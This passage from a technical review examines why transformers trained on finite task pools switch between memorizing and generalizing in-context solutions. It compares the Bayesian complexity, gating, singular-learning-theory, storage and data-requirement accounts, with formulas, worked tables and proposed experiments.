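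The counting argument can explain part of this, because a general rule that is hard to learn raises $n_{\text{icl}}$, and with it the number of tasks needed before the general rule can be learned first. But the argument assumes that the two solutions are learned separately, and in modular arithmetic they overlap. Even a network that has stored a and b must be able to compute $ax+by \bmod 29$, and the general solution needs the same computation after it has found a and b, so it is natural for the network to learn the seen tasks first.

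The topic model cannot explain why a network would move from solving the training tasks to the general solution. A specialized learner already has the lowest possible training loss, and more data only makes its stored topics more accurate. He et al. attribute the switch to limited storage, because a network that cannot store every task vector has to compute the vector from the prompt. In their experiments, accuracy on the training tasks dropped as accuracy on new tasks rose, most sharply in the two-layer networks. Cagnetta and Christensen's learner has no storage limit, and they made their transformers wide enough to avoid one.

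## Models that weigh predictive fit against complexity

Cagnetta and Christensen derive T\* from the amount of data that each solution requires. A related group of models takes the memorizing and generalizing predictors as given, without explaining how a network learns them, and describes which one training favors at a given moment. In the models of Wurgaft et al. and Carroll et al., training trades off how well a predictor fits the data against how complex it is. In the model of Chan et al., complexity has no direct role, and the network uses whichever predictor is more accurate on the current prompt.

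### Training as evidence for a predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues borrow a method from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains a learner's behavior as the best response to its data under its computational limits. They treat a network as a learner with two hypotheses, the memorizing predictor $M$ and the generalizing predictor $G$. The network's prediction on a prompt $S$ is a weighted average of the two:

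$$h(S)=\sigma(\eta)\,M(S)+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G(S).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta$ is the log posterior odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable $M$ is than $G$ after training. At $\eta=0$ the two predictors count equally, and at $\eta=3$ the memorizing predictor has 95% of the weight. Bayes' rule splits $\eta$ into two parts:

$$\eta=\log\frac{P(\text{training data}\mid M)}{P(\text{training data}\mid G)}+\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} .$$

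The first part is positive and grows during training, because $M$ fits sequences from the pool better than $G$ does. The second part is the learner's preference before it has seen any data. This part is negative if the learner prefers simple predictors, because $M$ has to contain the whole pool. In that case, the network starts out close to $G$ and moves to $M$ once the first part outweighs the second.

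Wurgaft and colleagues argue that using ridge regression early in training is Bayes-optimal for a learner that favors simple predictors. Raventós and colleagues had called this generalizing behavior non-Bayesian because the memorizing predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that this holds only for a learner with no preference between predictors.

### How fast the evidence grows

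Let $\Delta L(T)$ be the average training loss of $G$ minus that of $M$ for a pool of T tasks. An ideal learner would gain $\Delta L$ of evidence from every training sequence, or $n\,\Delta L$ from $n$ of them. Networks use data less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace $n$ by a smaller effective number. They start from the common observation that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, $L(n)\approx L(\infty)+A/n^{\alpha}$. They add up the excess $A/i^{\alpha}$ over training and divide the sum by the average loss of the predictor, which gives

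$$n_{\text{eff}}=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a hundred times as many sequences would provide only ten times as much evidence. They count training steps instead of sequences, which changes only the constant $\gamma$ because every batch has the same size.

This step is a heuristic, so the formula is best judged by how well it fits. The power law describes how fast a network's loss falls, and the derivation does not show that evidence for one predictor over another must build up at the same rate. The constant $\gamma$ also contains a predictor's loss, which differs between $M$ and $G$ and changes with T, yet the derivation treats $\gamma$ as one number.

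### Estimating the complexity of a predictor

They assume an initial preference in which each predictor $Q$ has probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. They include the exponent $\beta$ because this length may differ from the complexity of implementing $Q$ in a transformer.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but the length of any compressed description gives an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues combined the Python source code with the numbers it needs, such as the memorizer's table of tasks, then ran four standard compression programs on the result and kept the smallest output. The table's random numbers barely compress, so the memorizer's size grows roughly in proportion to T, while the generalizing predictor stays a short piece of code.

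The complexity estimate leaves out the numerical library that both programs call. A matrix inversion therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate, although it may be harder for a transformer to implement than a table lookup. The paper acknowledges this problem.

### When the memorizing predictor takes over

Putting the two parts together gives

$$\eta(n,T)=\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(T)-\Delta K(T),\qquad \Delta K(T)=\log 2\,\big(K_M(T)^\beta-K_G^\beta\big).$$

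The switch occurs at $\eta=0$. Solving for $n$ gives the time to transience:

$$n^*(T)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(T)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(T)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

A larger pool delays the switch in two ways. It makes the memorizer's table longer, which raises $\Delta K$, and it brings the two predictors closer together, which lowers $\Delta L$. The exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ is greater than one, so it amplifies both effects.

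To illustrate the sizes involved with invented values, let $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. Suppose each predictor's code takes 4,000 bits and each stored task takes 256 bits (eight 32-bit numbers).

| T | $\Delta K$ | Sequences until the switch, if $\Delta L$ stays at 0.10 | $\Delta L$ if it halves with each row | Sequences until the switch in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55 | 300,000 | 0.10 | 300,000 |
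| 256 | 139 | 1.9 million | 0.05 | 7.7 million |
| 1,024 | 314 | 9.8 million | 0.025 | 160 million |

The formula also gives T\* for a fixed training budget. At a given $n$, the evidence falls with T and the complexity penalty rises, so they cross at one pool size. If $\Delta L$ changed little and the table dominated the memorizer's length, that size would be

$$T^*\propto n^{(1-\alpha)/\beta}.$$

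In this account, T\* therefore keeps rising with more training and does not converge. For very small pools, $\Delta K$ is close to zero and the memorizing predictor is favored almost from the start.

Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the time to transience, $n^*$, can approach infinity when the pool is so large that the two predictors give nearly the same output. But the memorizing predictor has a slightly lower training loss at every finite pool size $T$, so $n^*$ is finite, though it may be far longer than any practical run. In the storage limit of Gibson and colleagues, by contrast, the time diverges at a finite pool size.

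### Three tasks, three fitted parameters

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three tasks. The first, *Balls and Urns*, is the topic model with urns for topics and balls for tokens. The second is linear regression with a finite pool. The third is a version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification task in which every copy of an item carries random noise, so the query never exactly matches its copy in the prompt. In this task, the memorizing and generalizing predictors correspond to in-weights and in-context learning, respectively.

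They trained small transformers with 64-dimensional embeddings on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. To place a network between the two predictors, they used a relative distance,

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ. It is 0 for a network that matches $G$ and 1 for one that matches $M$. A network equally far from both scores 0.5 whether it is a blend of the two or unlike either, so they also checked the distances themselves.

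For each setup, they plotted a map of relative distance against T and training time, using 11 training runs. They then fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's predictions in 80% of the map and checked the remaining 20%. They did this for 72 maps with different prompt lengths, task dimensions and MLP widths.

| Task | Agreement between formula and network predictions | Correlation between $\sigma(\eta)$ and relative distance |
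|---|---|---|
| Balls and Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (rate of agreement) | 0.98 |

The formula uses only three parameters per map, whereas Park and colleagues had described their Markov-chain networks by fitting separate mixing weights at every combination of pool size and training time, which would take over 900 parameters for many of these maps. All three of the formula's parameters are necessary. Without $\alpha$, it predicts that networks memorize much too fast, and without $\beta$, it penalizes complexity far too strongly.

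The figures still overstate how much the formula predicts. The held-out conditions come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so the test mostly measures interpolation. The relative distance in the last column is computed from the same outputs that the parameters were fitted to, so it is not independent evidence either. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only on sequences from seen tasks and leave its extension to new tasks for later work.

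### Predictions beyond the fit

The formula implies that, at a fixed T, the relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $n^{1-\alpha}$. The measured curves for Balls and Urns matched this shape closely. The formula also implies that behavior should change fastest near the boundary $\eta=0$, and Wurgaft and colleagues report that it did. This second check adds little evidence, because they computed the rate of change from S-shaped curves already fitted to the data, and such curves are always steepest around their middle.

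The most informative prediction is that $n^*$ grows faster than T. Testing it required long training runs, with 100,000 steps for networks trained on up to 128 urns, two million for 256 urns, and ten million for 512 urns. The measured times to transience followed the formula, except that the networks trained on 256 and 512 urns switched later than predicted.

Networks with wider MLPs memorized larger pools, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that widening their small network raised the threshold. But $\beta$ is fitted at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width without predicting it.

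### Where the formula needs help

At $n=0$, the formula puts nearly all the weight on the generalizing predictor, which would mean that an untrained network could already solve new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after a hand-chosen minimum amount of training, once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. The account does not cover the stage in which the network acquires the general solution.

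They also had to correct the complexity estimate by hand in three classification setups with 16-dimensional items. The compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size, but the transformers clearly memorized small pools. Multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five restored a good fit. This suggests that looking up an item in the prompt is more complex for a transformer than the program's length indicates, which is the weakness of leaving out the library.

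The formula also matched the networks poorly late in training. It has $\sigma(\eta)$ approach 1, but many networks trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before they became full memorizers. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some of them closer to the predicted curve, so the long runs did this. In linear regression, however, it worked when the learning rate warmed up over 500 steps but failed when it warmed up over 5,000.

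Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks got closer to ridge but approached the memorizing predictor faster, so the relative distance kept rising. A network can approach both because it starts far from both. They expect such networks to turn away from ridge eventually, but these had not done so within 100,000 steps. The runs therefore confirm the measurements of Raventós and colleagues and cast doubt only on their extrapolation to unlimited training.

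### A gate that chooses by accuracy

Chan and colleagues explain the same switch without a preference for simplicity. Their model contains an in-weights predictor $g$, which looks only at the query, and an in-context predictor $h$, which averages the labels in the prompt. A gate $a(S)$ between 0 and 1 mixes them separately for each prompt:

$$f(S)=a(S)\,g(x)+\big(1-a(S)\big)\,h(S).$$

The in-weights predictor is a table with one entry for each possible query $x$. If $x$ has appeared $n_x$ times with noisy labels from C classes, the table's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most about

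$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n_x}{n_x}.$$

This error disappears with more data. The error of the in-context predictor does not, because some of the prompt's labels are irrelevant and the averaging gives them some weight. Chan and colleagues limit how sharply attention can distinguish similar items from dissimilar ones. If B is that limit and $k$ of the L labels are wrong for the query, the cross-entropy loss is at least

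$$\frac{k(1-C\epsilon)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt B}}+\epsilon(C-1),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small probability that the predictor always gives to every class. If the prompt contains no relevant label, the loss is $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

The paper's illustrative values are L = 8, C = 10, B = 1 and $\epsilon=0.001$, and the correct label appears 99.9% of the time. The table gives the point at which the in-weights bound falls below the lowest possible in-context loss, ignoring smaller terms.

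| Irrelevant labels among 8 | Lowest in-context loss | Appearances of the query before the table is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | about 1,900 |
| 4 | 0.13 | about 200 |
| 7 | 0.49 | about 30 |

In-context learning should therefore emerge when the data contain many rare classes and the prompt is usually informative. It should disappear class by class as the model sees enough examples of each, starting with the common classes. Chan and colleagues conclude that the distribution of classes matters only because it affects how learnable the data are.

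The permanent floor on the in-context loss depends on the limit B. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, attention can become arbitrarily sharp, so the in-context loss goes to zero. If there is no floor and every prompt contains the answer, nothing drives the gate away from in-context learning.

### How a gate could learn to choose

During training, a network has no direct information about which predictor will do better on new data. Chan and colleagues address this with regret analysis, a method from online learning. Regret is the total loss a learner accumulates while it updates, minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Each training example also serves as a test example, because the model predicts it before updating on it.

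They update the gate on the difference between the two predictors' losses, which makes the gate's problem linear and easy for gradient methods. The total loss of the combined model is then at most

$$\text{loss of the best in-weights predictor}+\text{Regret}_{\text{gate}}+\text{Regret}_{g}.$$

For standard algorithms, the gate's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{Jn}$, where $J$ is the number of distinct prompts. If $J$ stays fixed, the average regret goes to zero, and the gate ends up with the better predictor for each prompt.

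The bound is of little use when nearly every prompt is new, as in most experiments on in-context learning, because $J$ is then close to $n$ and the average regret need not shrink. Chan and colleagues note that with continuous inputs the gate needs a limited number of parameters, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. The bound also takes the in-context predictor as given. An extended version adds that predictor's own regret but does not derive how large this regret is for a transformer.

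### Tests on transformers and a language model

Chan and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to classify noisy vectors from ten classes, five common and five rare. Each prompt had one labelled example, which came from the query's class 90% of the time. To measure how hard memorization and in-context learning each were, they trained two more networks, one on prompts whose example always came from the query's class and one on prompts whose example never did. They tested in-context learning by shifting the labels so that a memorized label was always wrong.

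In-context learning appeared with small training sets and faded as the set grew, but lasted longer for rare classes. For some set sizes, the same network used its weights for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues does not describe this, because it uses a single pair of posterior odds for the whole network. With more input noise, the in-weights network never caught up with in-context learning, which persisted, as the theory predicts.

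When labels are noisy, accuracy alone can determine whether memorizing or copying from the prompt is better. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $p$, independently in the prompt and in the target. Recalling the main label fails with probability $p$, but copying the prompt's label fails with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$, the error rates are 10% and 18%, so memorizing is better. If the prompt and the target always have the same error, copying is never wrong.

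The gate theory fit the results on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, less well. In-context learning appeared on 1,603 rare classes and then faded, as expected. But with the strongest input noise, the transformer lost in-context learning even though the in-weights network never had a lower error than the in-context one. Chan and colleagues call this the most surprising case, and the gate theory does not explain it.

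They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. Four of the name-city pairs were real and four were invented. The fine-tuned model recalled all four real pairs and two of the invented ones. They then gave both the original and fine-tuned models prompts saying that each person lived in an invented city, "Kjheergg". The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice, and twice gave a garbled name that matched neither.

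Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning can be transient in real language models. The evidence shows only that a memorized fact can override a contradicting prompt. The model did not lose a general ability to infer new tasks, and it nearly always answered from the prompt when the prompt contained the well-known city of Toronto.

### Transient ridge as a trade-off in weight space

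Carroll and colleagues looked for the switch in their regression networks (d = 8, L = 16) without assuming the two predictors in advance. They gave every network the same 512 sequences, all from a task that every pool contained, and recorded its 16 predictions on each sequence at many points in training, so that each saved network became a point with 8,192 coordinates. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to all the runs together.

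The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge and the memorizing predictor, although the analysis used neither predictor. This partly answers the complaint that researchers choose the two predictors in advance. Networks with small pools went straight to the memorizer. As T grew towards the threshold, the paths bent further towards ridge before turning away. The two main directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of the networks' behavior.

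To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks, where many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over all weight settings. For large $n$, the log odds of the region around the memorizing solution against the region around ridge are approximately

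$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\log n .$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is how much lower the memorizer's training loss is, and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much higher its *local learning coefficient* is. This coefficient measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution, and it acts as an effective number of parameters. In an ordinary statistical model with $D$ parameters, it equals $D/2$, which gives the same $\frac D2\log n$ term as in the topic model.

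Ridge wins at first if it has the lower coefficient, and the memorizer takes over when

$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

For example, $\Delta\lambda=100$ and $\Delta\ell=0.01$ put the switch at about 117,000 samples, and halving the loss gap moves it to about 250,000. Evidence in this model grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity penalty grows slowly, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues use evidence that grows at a slowing rate and a fixed penalty. Both formulas give the same order of events. For the smallest pools, the memorizer has both lower loss and lower complexity, so the model memorizes from the start. For intermediate pools, the memorizer is more accurate but more complex, and for large pools its advantage in loss is too small to matter within a normal run.

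### Measuring complexity in trained networks

The local learning coefficient can be estimated from a network's weights. Carroll and colleagues took the final weights $w^*$, sampled many nearby settings with noisy gradient steps, and measured how much the loss rose on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\,b\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

The constant $b$ controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss, and a penalty keeps the samples near $w^*$. A solution in a flat, wide valley gets a low value because most nearby settings work almost as well.

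The coefficient depends on the architecture, so it is undefined for ridge and the memorizing predictor as mathematical functions. Carroll and colleagues used fully trained networks as stand-ins, with networks trained on small pools representing the memorizer and networks trained on the largest pools representing ridge. The memorizing networks' coefficient rose with T and passed that of ridge at about the pool size where transience began. The loss gap between the two predictors shrank as T grew, also as expected.

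Above 32 tasks, however, the memorizers' coefficient stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. If the plateau is real, the delay at larger pools must come from the shrinking loss gap alone. The memorizer's complexity also cannot be measured for pools above the threshold, where the theory matters most, because no trained network memorizes there.

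The largest gap is between Bayesian inference and training. The formula describes how probability shifts between regions of weight space as data accumulate, while gradient descent follows one path. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on an analogy and that the principle governing real training is still unknown. Their stated trade-off also covers only moves towards greater complexity, not the reverse order that He and colleagues found in modular arithmetic.

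The same kind of trade-off may apply outside in-context learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat image classification as a problem of sending the labels in as few bits as possible. The total number of bits for a predictor is the length of its description plus $n$ times the extra bits it needs per example. This total grows linearly with $n$, so the predictor that minimizes it changes from simple to accurate as data accumulate. In their test images, a digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue, its shape was reliable, and a watermark was informative but required memorizing many patterns. They report that networks changed the features they used in the order predicted by minimizing this total.

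### The objection that the answer is built in

All three accounts take the predictors as given. Wurgaft and colleagues then fit the curves, so their formula gives the time of the switch but does not explain how training produces either predictor. Because it includes only two candidates, it also cannot explain why training finds ridge among the many functions that are simpler than the memorizing predictor and have a slightly higher training loss. Turnbull and Simon derive the ridge-like stage from the order in which a kernel learns.

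The gradient experiment of Gibson and colleagues shows the same gap, because it moved the lower threshold without changing any predictor's loss or complexity. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could match this shift only with refitted parameters.

The symmetric pools of Turnbull and Simon are harder for this account to explain. Half of the vectors in such a pool are the negatives of the other half, so its shortest description is at most about half as long as an ordinary pool's. A complexity penalty should therefore make symmetric pools easier to memorize, yet the transformers memorized them later or not at all. The account can be right only if memorizing symmetric pools lowered the training loss much less than memorizing ordinary ones.

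Wurgaft and colleagues defend their level of explanation by arguing that the same pattern recurs in very different networks. Accounts based on induction heads fit classification and Markov chains, but transience also occurs in Balls and Urns, where a one-layer transformer never forms an induction head. An explanation that covers all these cases must refer to something they share, and loss and complexity are candidates. They also argue that competition between solutions is an assumption in the race models, whereas their own account explains where the competition comes from. They describe their account as deliberately top-down and leave open how gradient descent carries out the trade-off between loss and complexity.

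The argument from recurrence supports the qualitative pattern well, in which larger pools and shorter training favor the general solution. It supports the quantitative predictions less well, because $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ must be refitted for each setup. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the relation between program length and how complex a solution is for a transformer to implement as a crucial limitation. They suggest replacing program length with measures of effective parameters like the one Carroll and colleagues used. With such a measure, one could try to predict T\* for a network before training it, which none of these three models can yet do.

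## What sets the critical number of tasks

The models give different formulas for the number of tasks a network needs before it generalizes, partly because they describe different thresholds.

| Model | One task is | T\* | Effect of L and of d (or V) | Effect of longer training | Which threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | a regression vector | $d$ | none for L in long prompts; proportional to d | none once n is well above d² | none of the three; the seen tasks span the input space |
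| Race between circuits, classification | an item-label pair | $\propto L^{1.43}e^{-1.43\beta_0}$ | rises with L; no effect of d if it is large | none below T\* | T\* |
| Markov chains, lower boundary | a transition table | about 94, measured | no formula | none, because the race ends early | T\* for short runs |
| Markov chains, upper boundary | a transition table | about 7,000, fitted | no formula | none | capacity |
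| Kernel regression | a regression vector | no sharp value | longer prompts prolong the general stage | every finite pool ends in memorization | the point where the predictors coincide |
| Topic model | a topic | $V/(2G)$ | falls with L towards 1.2V; rises with V | for a corpus of n documents, the switch is at $nL/V$ | T\*, counted in documents |
| Fit against program length | any of several kinds | $\propto n^{(1-\alpha)/\beta}$ at a constant loss gap | only through the loss gap and the size of the stored table | keeps rising | T\* |
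| Fit against local complexity | a regression vector | the T at which $n/\log n=\Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell$ | no formula | rises | T\* |
| Gate that chooses by accuracy | a class of items | $n/n_c$ | rises with the share of irrelevant labels in the prompt | proportional to n | T\* |

Here $n_c$ is the number of times a class must appear before the weights predict its label better than the prompt. With n sequences spread evenly over T classes, each class appears n/T times, which gives the last formula. In the topic model, V/(2G) is the smallest pool for which the in-context rule comes first. For a given corpus, a network has enough data to specialize if n exceeds TV/L, so the switch is at T = nL/V.

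The rows differ most on the effect of longer training. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long, its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. If T\* grew as $n^p$, it could stay within that factor-of-two range only if p were below 1/2, so growth in proportion to n is unlikely for that network. The inference is loose because their threshold is the pool size at which extra data stops favoring memorization, and because their learning rate decayed to zero.

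Longer prompts raise T\* in the classification task because they surround the one useful example with more irrelevant ones. They lower T\* in the topic model because every extra token in a document helps to estimate its topic. The regression experiments do not show whether longer prompts raise or lower T\*, because Raventós and colleagues always doubled L together with d.

### A slow network or a full one

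Researchers saw that some networks memorize their training tasks while others learn to generalize before anyone had a theory to explain it. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the images by a different random matrix and reshuffled the ten labels. A transformer read 100 labelled images from one task and predicted each label from the examples before it.

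With few tasks, the network memorized them all, and its accuracy did not improve with more examples in the prompt. With more tasks, accuracy did improve with more examples, but only on tasks seen in training. With 8,192 or more, it improved on unseen tasks too. A network trained only on digit tasks classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a classifier trained on the same examples by gradient descent.

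To examine the last change, they trained 32 smaller transformers with different random seeds at each of several pool sizes. The final training losses fell into two clusters, one of memorizing networks and one of generalizing networks. The memorizing networks fit the data less well as the pool grew. At about 6,000 tasks, some runs reached a lower loss and solved new tasks, and with larger pools every run did. Unlike in linear regression, the generalizing runs had the lower training loss, so it is not surprising that they generalized.

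Kirsch and colleagues attributed the memorizing cluster to the network's fixed capacity. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they trained a plain MLP that received a single image and no examples, so it could only memorize. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

Later work raised a second possible explanation, a race between circuits. The evidence points to such a race in the transformers of Nguyen and Reddy and of Gibson and colleagues, whose runs also split into two groups near a threshold. A loss recorded after a fixed number of steps cannot show whether a memorizing network had run out of capacity or was still learning.

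A simple race does not explain everything that Kirsch and colleagues found either. Their networks went through a long plateau before the loss dropped, and it was longer for larger pools, whereas in the race models the time at which the general circuit forms does not depend on T. With too many tasks, the networks were still on the plateau when training stopped after 50,000 steps, so they generalized only at intermediate pool sizes. Larger batches shortened the plateau and widened this range. While on the plateau, the networks memorized small biases in the training data, and giving part of every batch the same label order removed the plateau. A little memorization seems to have helped start general learning, much as the two strategies helped each other in the network of Singh and colleagues.

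Modular arithmetic provides the clearest signs of limited storage. He and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy on seen tasks to limited storage, and the effect of depth also fits this explanation. After 200,000 steps on 256 tasks, a six-layer network had mostly reverted to memorizing, a four-layer network could still solve some new problems, and a two-layer network could not. If limited storage is the cause, the six-layer network had room to memorize all the training tasks, the four-layer network did not, and the two-layer network also lacked room for the general solution.

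How they built their batches also matters. Every batch contained each seen task equally often, and when they drew batches at random instead, the networks learned no tasks. Together with the batch-size results on digits, this suggests that T\* depends on gradient noise, which none of the formulas in the table include.

### Counting weights

Comparing the number of weights in a model with the amount of data needed to store each task gives a rough estimate of where storage could be the limit. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights. Memorizing one task takes eight numbers in the regression problem with d = 8, and 90 free probabilities for a ten-token Markov chain.

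| Network | Weights | Tasks at the threshold | Weights per stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regression network of Raventós and colleagues | 197,000 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 6 to 12 |
| Main regression network of Raventós and colleagues | 1.6 million | 16,384 to 32,768 | 6 to 12 |
| Regression network of Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million | 362 | about 900 |
| Markov-chain network, lower boundary | 98,000 | 94 | 12 |
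| Markov-chain network, upper boundary | 98,000 | 7,000 | 0.16 |

The first two rows both give about ten weights per stored number, but this agreement could be a coincidence. Ten weights per number is not a hard limit, because the Markov-chain network had the same ratio at its lower boundary and yet memorized many more chains when trained for longer. The network of Carroll and colleagues had roughly a hundred times as much room and still generalized, so storage was almost certainly not what stopped it from memorizing.

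At the upper boundary, each weight would have to hold about six probabilities, so the network cannot have stored the pool accurately. For Markov chains, this count supports Gibson and colleagues' explanation. It also fits their finding that networks memorized only part of the pool from roughly 256 chains on, where there are about four weights per probability. They add that two boundaries with different causes would explain why earlier papers disagreed. The count does not settle what sets the regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues.

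As Wurgaft and colleagues point out, limited storage does not explain why a network that cannot memorize learns the general solution instead of another function that underfits. In the digit experiments, no run reached a lower loss than the general solution. In regression, a network with too little capacity to memorize the whole pool could store part of it and approximate the rest.

### Shortage of data

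Cagnetta and Christensen explain early generalization by the amount of data that each solution needs. This can matter only when data are scarce, and in the experiments on fresh sequences they were not. Near the threshold, the main network of Raventós and colleagues had seen 128 million prompts with 16 targets each, or about 7,800 targets for every number in a pool of 32,768 tasks. A rule of one target per stored number, like the one in the topic model, would let the network memorize up to

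$$T=\frac{nL}{d}=\frac{1.28\times10^8\times16}{8}\approx 2.6\times10^8$$

tasks. The measured threshold is about 8,000 times lower.

The Markov-chain networks also had ample data. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 free probabilities, fewer than the number of tokens in 2,500 sequences of 256 tokens, and the networks trained for a million steps. The data requirement therefore gives an upper bound on T\*, and networks trained on a stream of fresh sequences switch far below it. The requirement should matter more when the corpus is fixed and small, as in the case Cagnetta and Christensen tested.

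### The shape of the pool

Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". Their main evidence is a comparison of transformers trained on pools of equal size but different fourth cumulants. Each pool held 256 tasks, or 2,048 numbers, which is very little for a 12-layer transformer to store, and every network saw each task equally often. Neither storage nor the number of repetitions can therefore explain why some networks memorized later than others.

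The conclusion is too strong as a rule for ordinary pools. Random pools become more Gaussian as the number of tasks T grows, so T predicts well how Gaussian a pool is. This change is smooth and does not by itself produce a sharp threshold.

Kernel theory also mispredicts the timing of memorization in transformers, where larger pools delay it. In a kernel, the leading memorizing component, at degree 5, has an eigenvalue about d² times smaller than that of the general component at degree 3, regardless of pool size. The theory therefore predicts that the general stage lasts longer in higher dimensions but not for larger pools. If transformers learn small components later, as networks that learn features may do, a nearly Gaussian pool would help explain why memorization is slow, and the two explanations are compatible.

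The number of tasks can also be a misleading measure when the tasks are too similar. In *Specialization-generalization transition in exemplar-based in-context learning*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions and varied both the number of tasks and their similarity. They distinguish specialized in-context learning, which works on new tasks only if they come from the pretraining distribution, from generalized in-context learning, which also works outside it. As task diversity increased, their networks moved from specialized to generalized learning, and a similar transition appeared in nonlinear settings.

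Similarity matters because the fraction of a new task that a network recovers at the general stage depends on the covariance of the seen tasks. For d = 8, L = 16 and noise variance 0.25, the kernel formula gives a recovered fraction of 59% in a direction where the variance of the seen tasks is 1, and 14% where it is 0.1. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not help.

A preference for simple solutions may also contribute, but the late memorization of symmetric pools and the order of learning in modular arithmetic suggest it is not the whole explanation.

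### Networks without attention

Most explanations of the general solution rely on attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, tested whether it is necessary by comparing transformers with plain MLPs and with MLP-Mixers, which apply one MLP across the positions of the prompt and another across the features at each position. On the regression task with d = 8, all three followed the memorizing predictor for small task pools and ridge for large ones. The switch therefore does not require attention, as the kernel results of Turnbull and Simon later confirmed.

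The critical number of tasks, T, depended on the architecture. In regression, transformers switched to general in-context learning at a somewhat smaller T than Mixers or plain MLPs. In a classification task similar to that of Nguyen and Reddy, Mixers switched at about the same T as transformers, and plain MLPs needed more tasks. These differences were modest, but there would be none if only the statistics of the pool mattered.

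The relative speed at which the memorizing and general solutions develop could explain these differences. An MLP without attention has to learn separately how to use each position in the prompt, which should slow the general solution and raise T\*. Tong and Pehlevan did not measure how fast each solution developed, so this remains a guess. Plain MLPs also failed completely to learn regression in context when prompts had more than 26 examples, while Mixers and transformers still learned it.

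### Experiments that separate the explanations

Three interventions would distinguish the explanations, because each changes something that matters in only some of them. In the table, a lower T\* means the network generalizes with fewer tasks.

| Explanation | More Gaussian pool, same T | Faster memorization, same network size | Wider network, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization is slow | no effect unless memorizing slows down | higher T\* | depends on which circuit speeds up more |
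| Storage is limited | no effect | no effect | higher T\* |
| The general solution needs less data | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| The seen tasks look Gaussian | lower T\* | shorter general stage | no clear prediction |
| The general solution is simpler | lower T\* only if the loss gap shrinks | no effect | higher T\* |

Turnbull and Simon ran the first experiment and found that the pool's shape mattered. But they trained all their transformers on 256 tasks, so they showed a delay in memorization at one pool size, not how far T\* moves. Measuring that still requires a sweep over T with pools adjusted to have almost no fourth cumulant. If the threshold fell from 16,384 tasks to a few hundred, then most of the original threshold would be due to the irregularities of random pools.

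Gibson and colleagues came closest to the second experiment when they told the network which chain it was seeing, but this changed more than the speed of memorization. A better test would raise the learning rate only for the MLPs that store the transition tables, which leaves the network's size and the best possible prediction unchanged, and then measure both thresholds. The upper threshold should stay near 7,000 if storage sets it, while a rise would mean that the apparent limit was at least partly due to slow learning.

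Several groups have run the third experiment, with conflicting results. Wurgaft and colleagues found that extra width favored memorization in their networks. Raventós and colleagues found the same in their small network but not in their main one.

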